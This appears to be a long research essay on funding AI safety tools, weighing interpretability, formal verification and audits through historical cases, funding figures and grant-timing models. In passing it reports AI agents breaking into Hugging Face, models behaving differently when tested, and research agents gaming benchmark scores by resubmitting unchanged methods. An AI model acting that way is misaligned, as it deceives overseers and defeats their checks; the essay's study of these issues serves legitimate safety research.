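Part of the disagreement comes from how far back the researchers looked. In TRACES, about 70% of the nonmission events happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them nonmission. A 20-year limit, which is roughly what Project Hindsight used, would remove 49 of the 70 and leave 21. If it removed none of the other 30, the nonmission share would still fall only to 21/51, or 41%. In practice it would remove some of those 30 too, so the share would fall less. So the look-back period matters a lot, but it can't explain the whole gap between 70% and 0.3%.

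Definitions explain more of the difference between the two studies' findings. TRACES sorted research by the scientist's motive, while Project Hindsight relied more on what the scientist did. If a chemist made a new magnetic material out of curiosity, TRACES could count the work as nonmission research and Hindsight could count it as technology. The TRACES teams also had a lot of freedom in classifying events, and they worked for an organisation with an interest in the answer.

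The two studies also looked at different stages of a technology's development. Project Hindsight examined upgrades, such as the step from the Minuteman I missile to the Minuteman II. An upgrade inherits all the science in the earlier version, so the new contributions are mostly engineering. TRACES examined new inventions and stopped at the first version, leaving out the engineering that came later. A technology's first design could depend heavily on basic research even if its next upgrade needs hardly any.

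### Medical advances and patents

Medicine has had a similar dispute. In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of the research behind ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. They judged that 62% of the key articles reported basic research, and that 41% had no clinical aim at the time. Advocates of basic research have often cited these figures. *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (Smith, 1987) criticised the study as unscientific and called for bigger and better ones.

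Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the earlier study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that its published method wasn't repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used their own method, surveying experts to choose five important advances and tracing the research behind them through publication databases. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic. Grant and colleagues warn that their method also has significant limitations, so their result doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how much the answer can change with the method and the field of medicine.

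Looking further back tends to reveal more basic research here too. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on the benefits of animal research, cites a study of two recent drugs, one for cancer and one for cystic fibrosis. The most influential publications behind them spanned 46 and 47 years, and many were basic research.

All these studies start from a success and work backwards, so they can't show how often research leads to anything useful. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study that worked forwards from 101 articles, published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major treatment or way of preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the proposed technologies in randomised trials, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Only five were licensed for clinical use, and one came into wide use.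 An interpretability funder could therefore be wrong to expect her particular project to lead to a tool, even if she is right that a future tool will depend on research like it.

In the largest attempt to measure how inventions connect to research, *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided hand-picked examples by linking 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through citations. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, and a patent that cites that patent is two steps away. They found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier article, and that 80% of articles cited at least once connect to a later patent. Most of these links are two to four steps long.

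These figures make it hard to argue that science and invention have little to do with each other. But a citation doesn't show that the inventor needed the article. She may have read it after finishing the invention, and a chain of four citations could connect her to something she had never heard of. The method also misses knowledge so familiar that nobody cites it. None of these studies can show whether a tool would have been impossible without a particular finding, because that requires looking at individual cases.

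### The steam engine worked before anyone could explain it

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a spray of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which worked the pump.

The engine wasted about 99% of the heat in its coal. In 1765, James Watt realised that much of the waste came from cooling and reheating the cylinder on every stroke. He let the steam condense in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. This greatly cut coal use, and Watt did it without a general theory of heat engines.

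Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of that theory in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's engine. He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work an engine could get from heat. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and cooling water at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. With steam at 200°C, it is 38%. The formula told engineers how much room for improvement they had and that hotter steam would give them more. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his own engine.

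Newcomen's steam engine, which people sometimes cite as evidence that engineers don't need science, relied on atmospheric pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli and others had demonstrated in the previous century. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew. But the steam engine was useful for a century before anyone had a theory of it, and it gave scientists a reason to develop one.

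### The nuclear reactor needed one particular finding

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two, those two could make other nuclei release four, and so on. He applied for a patent the next year, but he didn't know which element would behave like this, and his experiments didn't find one.

The missing finding came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Within months, several teams showed that each split releases more than one neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, less than four years after the discovery.

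Whether a reactor works depends on a number called k, the average number of further splits that each atomic split causes. If a reaction starts with 1,000 splits and k is 1.1, there will be about two million splits in the round 80 rounds later. With a k of 0.9, the reaction will have died out by then. A reactor with a k of 0.9 therefore generates practically no power, so engineers can't rely on it for a little power while they gradually improve it.

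A large grant to build a reactor would have been useless to Szilard in 1933. A grant to test every known element might have helped, though someone would still have had to recognise the result. Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements.

The transistor is a less clear-cut example. It needed the theory of electrons in solids, but *Pasteur's quadrant*, an essay on Stokes's idea, describes the research behind the transistor as alternating rapidly between basic and applied work. Once the general theory existed, the researchers could look for the remaining findings while they tried to build the device.

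### A test for AI tools

These cases suggest that a funder considering an AI tool could ask whether someone can build a useful version, even a poor one, without the missing research finding. If so, only the tool's later improvement depends on the finding, and building can start. If not, the design itself depends on it, and the money would do more good if it were spent on looking for the finding.

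Verified software passes the test because a proof checker works without any information about the model that wrote the program. Compact proofs about large models don't yet pass, since they depend on mechanisms that nobody has worked out.

Whether a method is good enough depends on the job. A deception detector that does somewhat better than chance can help an investigator decide which transcripts to read first, much as an engine that wastes 99% of its heat can still drain a mine. It can't certify that a model has no hidden aims, and a slightly better detector may be no closer to doing so. People who want such a certificate are in a similar position to Szilard in 1933. They can say what the tool has to do, but they don't know what it should measure.

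Funders should expect some of their answers to be wrong, as the assurances about the Lance missile were. A prototype is a relatively cheap way to test them. Project Hindsight recommends using prototypes more, and cites the Mark 56 and 57 naval mines, whose developers showed that a prototype worked before production started. If an AI prototype fails because nobody knows what to measure, the funder loses the cost of the prototype, but researchers gain a more precise question to work on.

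### Learning from failure

Steam engineers could learn from more than a century of boiler explosions. Each explosion was obvious and left wreckage that people could examine, and none threatened a whole country. In 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then introduced rules for boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code a few years later.

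Some AI failures can also be studied afterwards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could study what the agents had written and done. But a sufficiently capable model might do so much damage that there is no chance to try again. AI companies also don't have a century to wait for a theory, as steam engine builders did before Carnot, if models keep improving at anything like the present rate.

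Trial and error is likely to work less well for AI verification tools than it did for steam engines, which makes scientific understanding more valuable. When a mine's pumping engine failed, the flooding made it obvious. A detector that misses a model's hidden aim gives the same result as it would for a model without one, so its builders may not find out that it needs fixing. An AI model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

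The Chicago reactor is a better guide to building something when failure could be disastrous. Fermi's team first built piles of uranium and graphite that were too small to sustain a chain reaction. They then built the full reactor layer by layer, measured the neutrons as it grew and predicted at which layer the reaction would sustain itself. They could predict this because they had a theory that connected the safe measurements to the dangerous case. AI researchers can plant hidden aims in models and count how many a tool finds, but they have no comparable theory to predict how well the tool would work on a more capable model that had developed its own aims and was trying to hide them.

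## How do funders divide the money, and how do they judge what they give up?

Funders have to divide their money before anyone knows for certain which AI tools depend on a missing scientific finding. They also have far more to divide than they did two years ago. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which is similar to the total its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives for all causes in 2025.

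These totals don't show how much goes to interpretability, formal verification or audit work. Other evidence gives only a partial answer.

### What the totals leave out

Funding figures can refer to money that is announced (planned), committed (promised to a particular recipient) or spent (already used to pay for salaries or computers). These amounts can differ greatly. For example, Coefficient Giving describes a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is less than $23 million a year, and Epoch may still be spending it in 2029.

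Many figures for other funders are estimates. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers, lists expected giving for 2026 of $350 million by Longview Philanthropy, $250 million by the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million by Macroscopic. With Coefficient and several smaller funders, the total is nearly $1.8 billion. The Longview figure comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation figure is based on $130 million of grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. The bulletin also counts some money twice, because some funders give to others. Even for 2025, it lists $400 million for Coefficient, while Coefficient itself reports $351 million.

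Few people have tried to split such totals by type of research. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong that found 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. This evidence is second-hand, and the $28 million is only a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient reports for its broader category that year.

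The biggest unknown is probably what AI companies spend. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all employed interpretability researchers, but they don't publish what this work costs. Private investors also fund some interpretability work. Goodfire, the interpretability company that will work inside OpenAI, raised $50 million in April 2025.

Counting people helps a little in estimating how the money is divided. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Assuming each costs $500,000 a year including computing, that is $15–30 million a year. The estimate leaves out ambitious interpretability. People are harder to count in formal verification and auditing, because many who could do this work are verifying cryptography or testing corporate networks and may not consider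 themselves AI safety researchers.

### What recent calls ask for

A funder's call for proposals shows its priorities more clearly than its total budget does. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. It marked eight areas as favourites and discouraged applications in three others by setting a high bar.

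Seven of the 21 areas concerned model transparency. The only favourite among them was using white-box techniques for practical tasks, such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it fail. According to the call, researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat black-box methods. The three discouraged areas were designing new, more transparent kinds of model, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

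Formal verification wasn't on the list. Open Philanthropy (2025) came closest in a companion guide, which invited researchers to reverse-engineer more small networks and test whether understanding them better gives shorter proofs, as the compact-proofs experiment suggested. Another favourite area, estimating how often a model will misbehave in rare situations, is close to ARC's work on heuristic explanations. Open Philanthropy said that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well and wasn't meant to be an objective ranking, so the omission is only weak evidence against verification research.

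Newer calls for proposals are easier to match to one kind of work. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran two in the spring of 2026, one on interpretability (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*) and one on trustworthy AI (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*). ARIA, which moved £18 million from a machine-learning team into tools, also funds the small projects listed in its *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is about what countries other than the US and China can do to make AI safer. AI companies also make grants, such as those described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

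| Call | Sum | Stage | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | $300,000–1 million per project | Offered | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million or more, per project | Offered | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks |
| ARIA, small projects | Up to £500,000 each for 15 projects | Awarded | Mathematical approaches, including formal verification |
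| ARIA, cybersecurity | £20 million in total | Offered, with eight projects under way | Software with machine-checked proofs |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million in total | Planned | Includes independent evaluation and checking international agreements |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per grant | Offered as credits | Safety research on open-weight models |

These sums can't be added up into a budget for each field. A range per project doesn't give a total unless the funder also says how many projects it will support. ARIA's 15 small projects can cost at most £7.5 million together, but they include both formal verification and work on getting models to reveal what they know. Thinking Machines' credits pay for its own training service, so they can't pay a researcher's salary.

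Government money is just as hard to classify. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release. Much of the institute's work resembles an audit, but the announcement gives no figure for audit tools. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international research fund that started with about £15 million in July 2025. Its research areas range from interpretability to complexity theory and economics, so its total can't be assigned to one of the three fields either.

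The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes three ways for the US federal government to support interpretability. The government would make interpretability a strategic priority in the national research plan, so that Congress could fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Agencies would work with companies to find weaknesses in AI systems used for national security, then use interpretability to fix them. When agencies buy AI for high-stakes uses, they would favour systems that are easier to understand.

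The proposal names no sum, so its opportunity cost can't be judged. The buying rule also needs a ranking of how interpretable different systems are, which the memo says is currently hard to define. The national plan is meant for research that industry is unlikely to fund because it may not bring quick commercial returns. Companies already fund some interpretability research, so the memo's case for public money is stronger for long-term work on full understanding, and for research independent of the companies, than for tools a company would build anyway.

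### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders compare problems by asking how much good solving each one would do (importance), how much progress more work would bring (tractability), and how little others are spending on it (neglectedness). MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, has a page called *Coefficient Giving* for people who want to train with Coefficient's technical safety team. The tasks listed there include assessing these three factors and interviewing outside experts.

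The method can be written as a multiplication:

good per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three parts are importance, tractability and neglectedness. When someone multiplies them, the units in the middle cancel, leaving the good that an extra dollar does. Here is an example with invented numbers:

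| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving it completely | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share solved by a 10% increase in resources | 1% | 0.5% |
| Current spending | $100 million | $20 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 10% | 50% |
| Share solved by the extra $10 million | 1% | 2.5% |
| Value of the extra $10 million | 10 | 15 |

Problem B is less important and harder to make progress on, but money does more good there because so few others fund it. If another funder gave B $80 million first, an extra $10 million would increase spending by only 10% and be worth 3. A funder applying this method to interpretability and verification therefore needs to know current spending, which is the hardest number to find.

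A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. Researchers may be avoiding proofs about large language models because they expect structureless noise to make such proofs fail. The formula accounts for this only if funders estimate tractability honestly. Someone who counts low spending in a field's favour, without asking why it is low, will tend to fund hopeless projects.

### Would someone else pay?

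A funder's decision depends on marginal value, the good done by the next grant rather than the average grant. A first grant might pay for a secure room where auditors can inspect a model's weights, while a second room at the same company would add much less. Sometimes later money adds more than earlier money, because half the cost of a secure room may buy nothing useful.

A grant also does less good than it seems to if someone else would have paid for the same project. Let V be the project's value and p the chance that another funder would have paid for it. If the grant frees up that funder's money, let A be the value of what she does with it instead. The grant's effect is then

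(1 − p) × V + p × A

Suppose an interpretability project is worth 10 and has a 70% chance of finding another funder, who would otherwise spend the money on something worth 4. Paying for the project has an expected effect of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Paying for a proof tool worth only 7, with a 10% chance of finding another funder, has a higher expected effect of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7. ARIA's change of course followed similar reasoning.

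It also matters who the other funder is, much more for audits than for machine-checked proofs. An AI company may be willing to pay for its own audit, so p could be close to 1. Philanthropic money could still be valuable, because people have more reason to trust an auditor who doesn't depend on the company for income.

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. It should therefore consider how much good a grant does per hour of staff time, as well as per dollar. Suppose a $1 million grant does 3 units of good and takes 50 hours to investigate, while a $20 million grant does 30 units of good and takes 100 hours. The small grant does twice as much good per dollar, but the large one does five times as much per hour. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should choose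 the large one.

Coefficient has moved in this direction. Most of its grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One, for $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute meant to bring top mathematicians into AI safety.

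Faster decisions let each employee do more, but leave less time to find out what other funders are planning. A preference for large grants could hurt small projects, such as a new proof tool, even if they would do more good per dollar. Smaller funders can support such projects. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with about $6 million and one full-time employee, relying on outside "regrantors" who make their own decisions. Coefficient made 226 grants with about $400 million and now has 70 people.

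### What 53 experts said

Funders often ask experts to rate research areas. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did this for 105 areas of technical safety and security research between December 2024 and March 2025. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that IAPS invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area, and that 53 took part. About half were academics.

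Respondents chose the fields they knew and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- *Importance:* solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- *Tractability:* about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

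The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can be at most 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. These are some of the results, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
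| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 12.5 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.8 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
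| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The respondents preferred practical interpretability to work on its foundations, as Open Philanthropy did in its call. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" was among the five areas they disagreed about least. Feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to ambitious interpretability, had the second most disagreement.

Experts disagreed most about verifiable architectures, the area that includes guaranteed safe AI. Its tractability averaged 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, but ratings typically differed from that average by about 1.7 points. Some experts evidently thought $10 million would achieve a lot, while others thought it would achieve very little.

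Auditing mechanisms drew too few ratings to rank, as did the other three areas under "accountability", which is different from scoring low. The researchers deliberately left out most governance work and recruited mainly technical researchers, so the people most likely to know about audits may not have taken part. Some parts of audit infrastructure appear under other names, such as confidential computing, which could help an auditor test a model without the weights leaking.

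### Why the scores don't give a budget

Practical interpretability scored 17.5 and formal verification 11.8, but funders have several reasons not to divide money in proportion to these scores. A proportional split of $10 million would give about $6 million to practical interpretability and $4 million to formal verification.

The averages come from very few people. Interpretability foundations scored 0.23 less than formal verification, but if one of the seven people who rated its tractability had given it one more point, it would have scored 12.05 and come out ahead. The gap between 17.5 and 11.8 is harder to explain by chance, though the uncertainty is still large. The published variances give rough 95% ranges of 15 to 20 for practical interpretability and 5 to 17 for feature and circuit analysis. With so few ratings, the true ranges are probably wider.

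Different people also rated different areas. If verification researchers are more cautious than interpretability researchers about what $10 million can buy, their field will score lower even if its prospects are equally good. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research, because the survey was anonymous.

Multiplying the ratings causes another problem. Each factor in the earlier formula measures something, such as a share of the problem solved, but the numbers from 1 to 5 are just labels for how much someone agrees with a statement. An area rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as tractable as one rated 2. If the researchers had labelled the same answers 0 to 4, practical interpretability would have scored 10.1 and formal verification 5.9, and practical interpretability's lead would have grown from 48% to 72%.

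Even perfect scores wouldn't be enough, because the value of more money depends on how much an area already has. Suppose each doubling of spending on an area adds the same amount of value, and that the scores correctly measure how much. The next dollar should then go wherever the score divided by current spending is higher. The best way to divide a new $10 million changes completely with what others are spending:

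| Already spent on practical interpretability | Already spent on formal verification | Best split of the new $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $7.9 million to interpretability, $2.1 million to verification |
| $60 million | $10 million | All to verification |
| $10 million | $60 million | All to interpretability |

In the second row, interpretability has the higher score but gets nothing, because 17.5/60 is much less than 11.8/10. The survey's definition of tractability partly accounts for a field's present size, since respondents could consider it when judging what an extra $10 million would achieve. But their answers cover only the first $10 million. A funder with $100 million would need to know what the tenth $10 million would achieve, and one who spread $10 million over all 76 areas in proportion to their scores would need to know what about $114,000 would achieve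 in formal verification. Respondents weren't asked about either amount.

The scores also leave out how the areas depend on each other. Many of the interpretability methods that researchers validate and apply come from work on foundations and circuits, so a funder who followed the ranking and stopped paying for that work might find after a few years that there was little new to apply. Applied work can also inform work on foundations. Practical tests showed that sparse autoencoders were less useful than Google DeepMind's researchers had hoped, which was valuable information for people working on foundations. Compact proofs depend on both verification and interpretability, so neither field's score includes the value of combining them.

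The two questions also differ in scope, since importance is about solving an area completely and tractability is about making measurable progress. A modest improvement in detecting deception could be easy to measure but far from good enough to certify a model. Multiplying the ratings gives such an area full credit for a solution, even though $10 million may not bring that solution any closer to use.

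O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of a $10 million budget and a two-year period puts long-term research at a disadvantage. They separately list areas that experts considered important but hard to advance on that scale, and suggest that these need larger programmes lasting several years. One is a mechanistic understanding of how language models reason, which scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, though from only three and four ratings respectively. The warning about scale was reasonable for a funder with $10 million in 2025, but Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone is 16 times as large.

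The ratings also date from before AI systems became good at verifying software. However, the survey asked about verifying AI systems themselves, so an expert could be impressed by the proof of Signal's code and still give the same score today.

### Separate rankings for importance and cost

More recently, Irregular, an AI security company, worked with the research organisation RAND and others to rank priorities for protecting AI systems without the multiplication. They drew on more than 20 experts from AI companies, other industries, government and universities. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes separate lists of the ten most important areas and the ten most cost-effective.

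The experts considered shared resources, assessment protocols and ways of responding to incidents the most cost-effective work. The most important areas tended to need government action, partnerships between companies and governments, or deep technical research, for instance to make confidential computing widely usable. Many of these areas were also among the hardest to carry out.

The IAPS survey found a similar pattern. Most of the areas it listed as important but hard to advance with $10 million concerned security, including confidential computing. Neither group of experts was large, but their agreement makes the pattern more believable. Funders could therefore divide audit work, with a small foundation paying people to write assessment protocols and a government or very large foundation funding confidential computing. A single score would hide this distinction, because an important but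 expensive project could get the same score as a cheap but less important one.

Irregular's rankings are about security, so they don't show whether the next grant should go to interpretability or formal verification. Ratings of this kind also don't make experts weigh opportunity costs. In the IAPS survey, respondents could give every area a 5, and 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. A funder could learn more by describing two specific projects to experts, telling them what others already spend on each field, and asking which project they would cancel to pay for the other.

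## When should research and tool-building run in parallel, and when should one wait?

A funder who can't pay for both research and a tool this year may be able to pay for them over several years, but she has to choose which to fund first. If she funds the tool first, the research may later show that it needed a different design, but if she waits for the research, the tool may arrive too late to help.

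### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. His argument for waiting is that it is hard to predict far ahead which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on one AI safety method may find that she worked on the wrong problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made the work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

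But he thinks some things are worth more if people do them early:

- *Course setting.* If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding out sooner saves more wasted effort.
- *Self-improvement.* People who learn a skill early can use it for longer.
- *Growth.* An hour spent attracting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of their work later.
- *Serial depth.* Some work has stages that can't overlap, just as builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. Ord is least certain about how much this matters.

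Both interpretability and verification include some work that is best started early and some that is better left until later. Trained auditors and secure access to model weights will be useful whichever tests turn out to matter, so they are worth starting early. A detector tuned to today's models is much more exposed to nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing what will be useful later. Ord makes an exception for early research that helps set the direction of later work. Google DeepMind's disappointing year with sparse autoencoders did this.

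He also wrote at a time when surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. If only a few years are left, waiting brings less new knowledge, and newly trained people have less time to contribute. Five new auditors can do 50 person-years of work in ten years, but only 10 in two years. However, the number of stages that must be done in sequence matters more when time is short, because research with four one-year stages can't be finished in three years, however much is spent on it.

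In another essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world. He thinks this uncertainty matters for what each person should do, and even more for how people divide the work. A group of funders can prepare for both a three-year and a thirty-year wait, which one researcher can't easily do.

### Getting protection in place before the danger

While Ord discusses when to do each kind of work, *Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, discusses when technologies arrive. It proposes that governments and other funders influence this timing so that technologies that reduce risk come sooner relative to those that create it. Governments already do this when they favour low-emission technologies over polluting ones. Sandbrink and colleagues think the idea may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and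 AI.

On this view, the value of finishing a tool sooner depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose companies will release a dangerous kind of model in 2030, and most of the damage would come within a year. A grant that brings a detector forward from 2031 to 2029 could prevent much of that damage, but one that brings it forward from 2036 to 2034 would achieve little.

Proof checkers and interpretability findings can also help companies build more capable models, so it isn't always clear whether they reduce risk. A funder has to ask whether a project would speed up protection more than it speeds up the danger. She should also ask whether it would change the timing at all, as ARIA did about its planned machine-learning team.

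### What waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows what a funder gains and loses by waiting. A research project costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of producing the finding that a tool needs. The tool costs another $10 million to build, and is worth $100 million with the finding and nothing without it.

If the funder pays for both at once, she spends $20 million for an even chance of $100 million. Her average gain is $50 million − $20 million = $30 million.

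If she waits, she builds the tool only if the research succeeds. Let d be the chance that the delay forfeits the benefit, for instance because a company releases the dangerous model before the tool is ready. Her average gain, in millions of dollars, is then

0.5 × (100 × (1 − d) − 10) − 10 = 35 − 50d

Waiting is better only if d is below 10%. It saves $5 million on average, because it avoids a 50% chance of spending $10 million on a useless tool, but it puts an expected $50 million at risk. If the research had an 80% chance of success, waiting would be better only if d were below 2.5%. With a 20% chance of success, the threshold would be 40%.

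The size of d depends on the length of the delay. If the research and the tool take two years each, doing them in sequence delivers the tool after four years instead of two. If each extra year brings a 10% chance of losing the benefit, d is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the funder should pay for both at once. If the yearly chance is 4%, d is about 8% and she should wait. Two funders who agree about the science could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

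The answer also depends on how the tool relates to the finding:

| Situation | Average gain from both at once | Average gain from waiting | When waiting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is useless without the finding | 30 | 35 − 50d | d is below 10% |
| The tool is worth $30 million without the finding | 45 | 45 − 65d | Never |
| The finding forces the funder to rebuild half the tool | 27.5 − 25d | 35 − 50d | d is below 30% |
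| The finding forces her to rebuild all of it | 25 − 50d | 35 − 50d | Always |

In the second row, the funder would build the tool whatever the research found, so waiting saves nothing. Proof checkers for software and most audit records are like this. In the last row, the funder has to start again after the finding, so the first version is wasted and the time is lost too. A certificate that a model has no hidden aims could turn out this way, since its design depends on a finding nobody has made. The third row assumes that rebuilding half the tool costs $5 million and causes half the delay.

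These sums leave out the help a tool can give researchers. If an early version of the tool raised the chance of the finding from 50% to 60%, doing both at once would gain $60 million − $20 million = $40 million in the first row's situation, more than waiting could gain even with no risk of delay.

A funder can also start only the slow parts of the tool. Of the $10 million, $3 million might pay for secure access and trained staff, which take two years, while the other $7 million pays for software that AI can help write in weeks. If she pays for the research and the slow parts now, and for the software only if the research succeeds, her average gain is

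0.5 × (100 − 7) − 10 − 3 = $33.5 million

This ignores the few weeks the software takes. It is better than paying for everything at once, and better than waiting if d is above 3%. It will also become a more common option as AI speeds up programming, because people and institutions will then cause a larger share of the delay.

### What will AI speed up first?

AI has become good at writing proofs partly because a proof checker can grade every attempt, but there is no equally reliable way to grade an explanation of what a model is doing.

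In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a more general distinction between "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, though people can still judge some of them reliably, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The most worrying fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. The researchers think safety research contains many of these, such as deciding what a probe's result on one model implies about a more capable successor.

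Anthropic has shown how much AI can do when graders exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small models. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on several benchmarks. Five agents worked on each problem and shared their results.

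For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. On all seven problems that received ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

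Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of that advantage could be luck. If a method's score typically varies by 2 points from run to run, the best of 150 runs will be about 5 points above the method's average. Some agents tried to exploit this variation. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

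The agents also depended on people to choose good benchmarks. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. And they had no metric to optimise on problems that nobody had learned to measure.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the audit covered only the ten chosen problems, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for its score, so the result is much weaker evidence about problems the audit can't detect.

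### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work that is harder to grade. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

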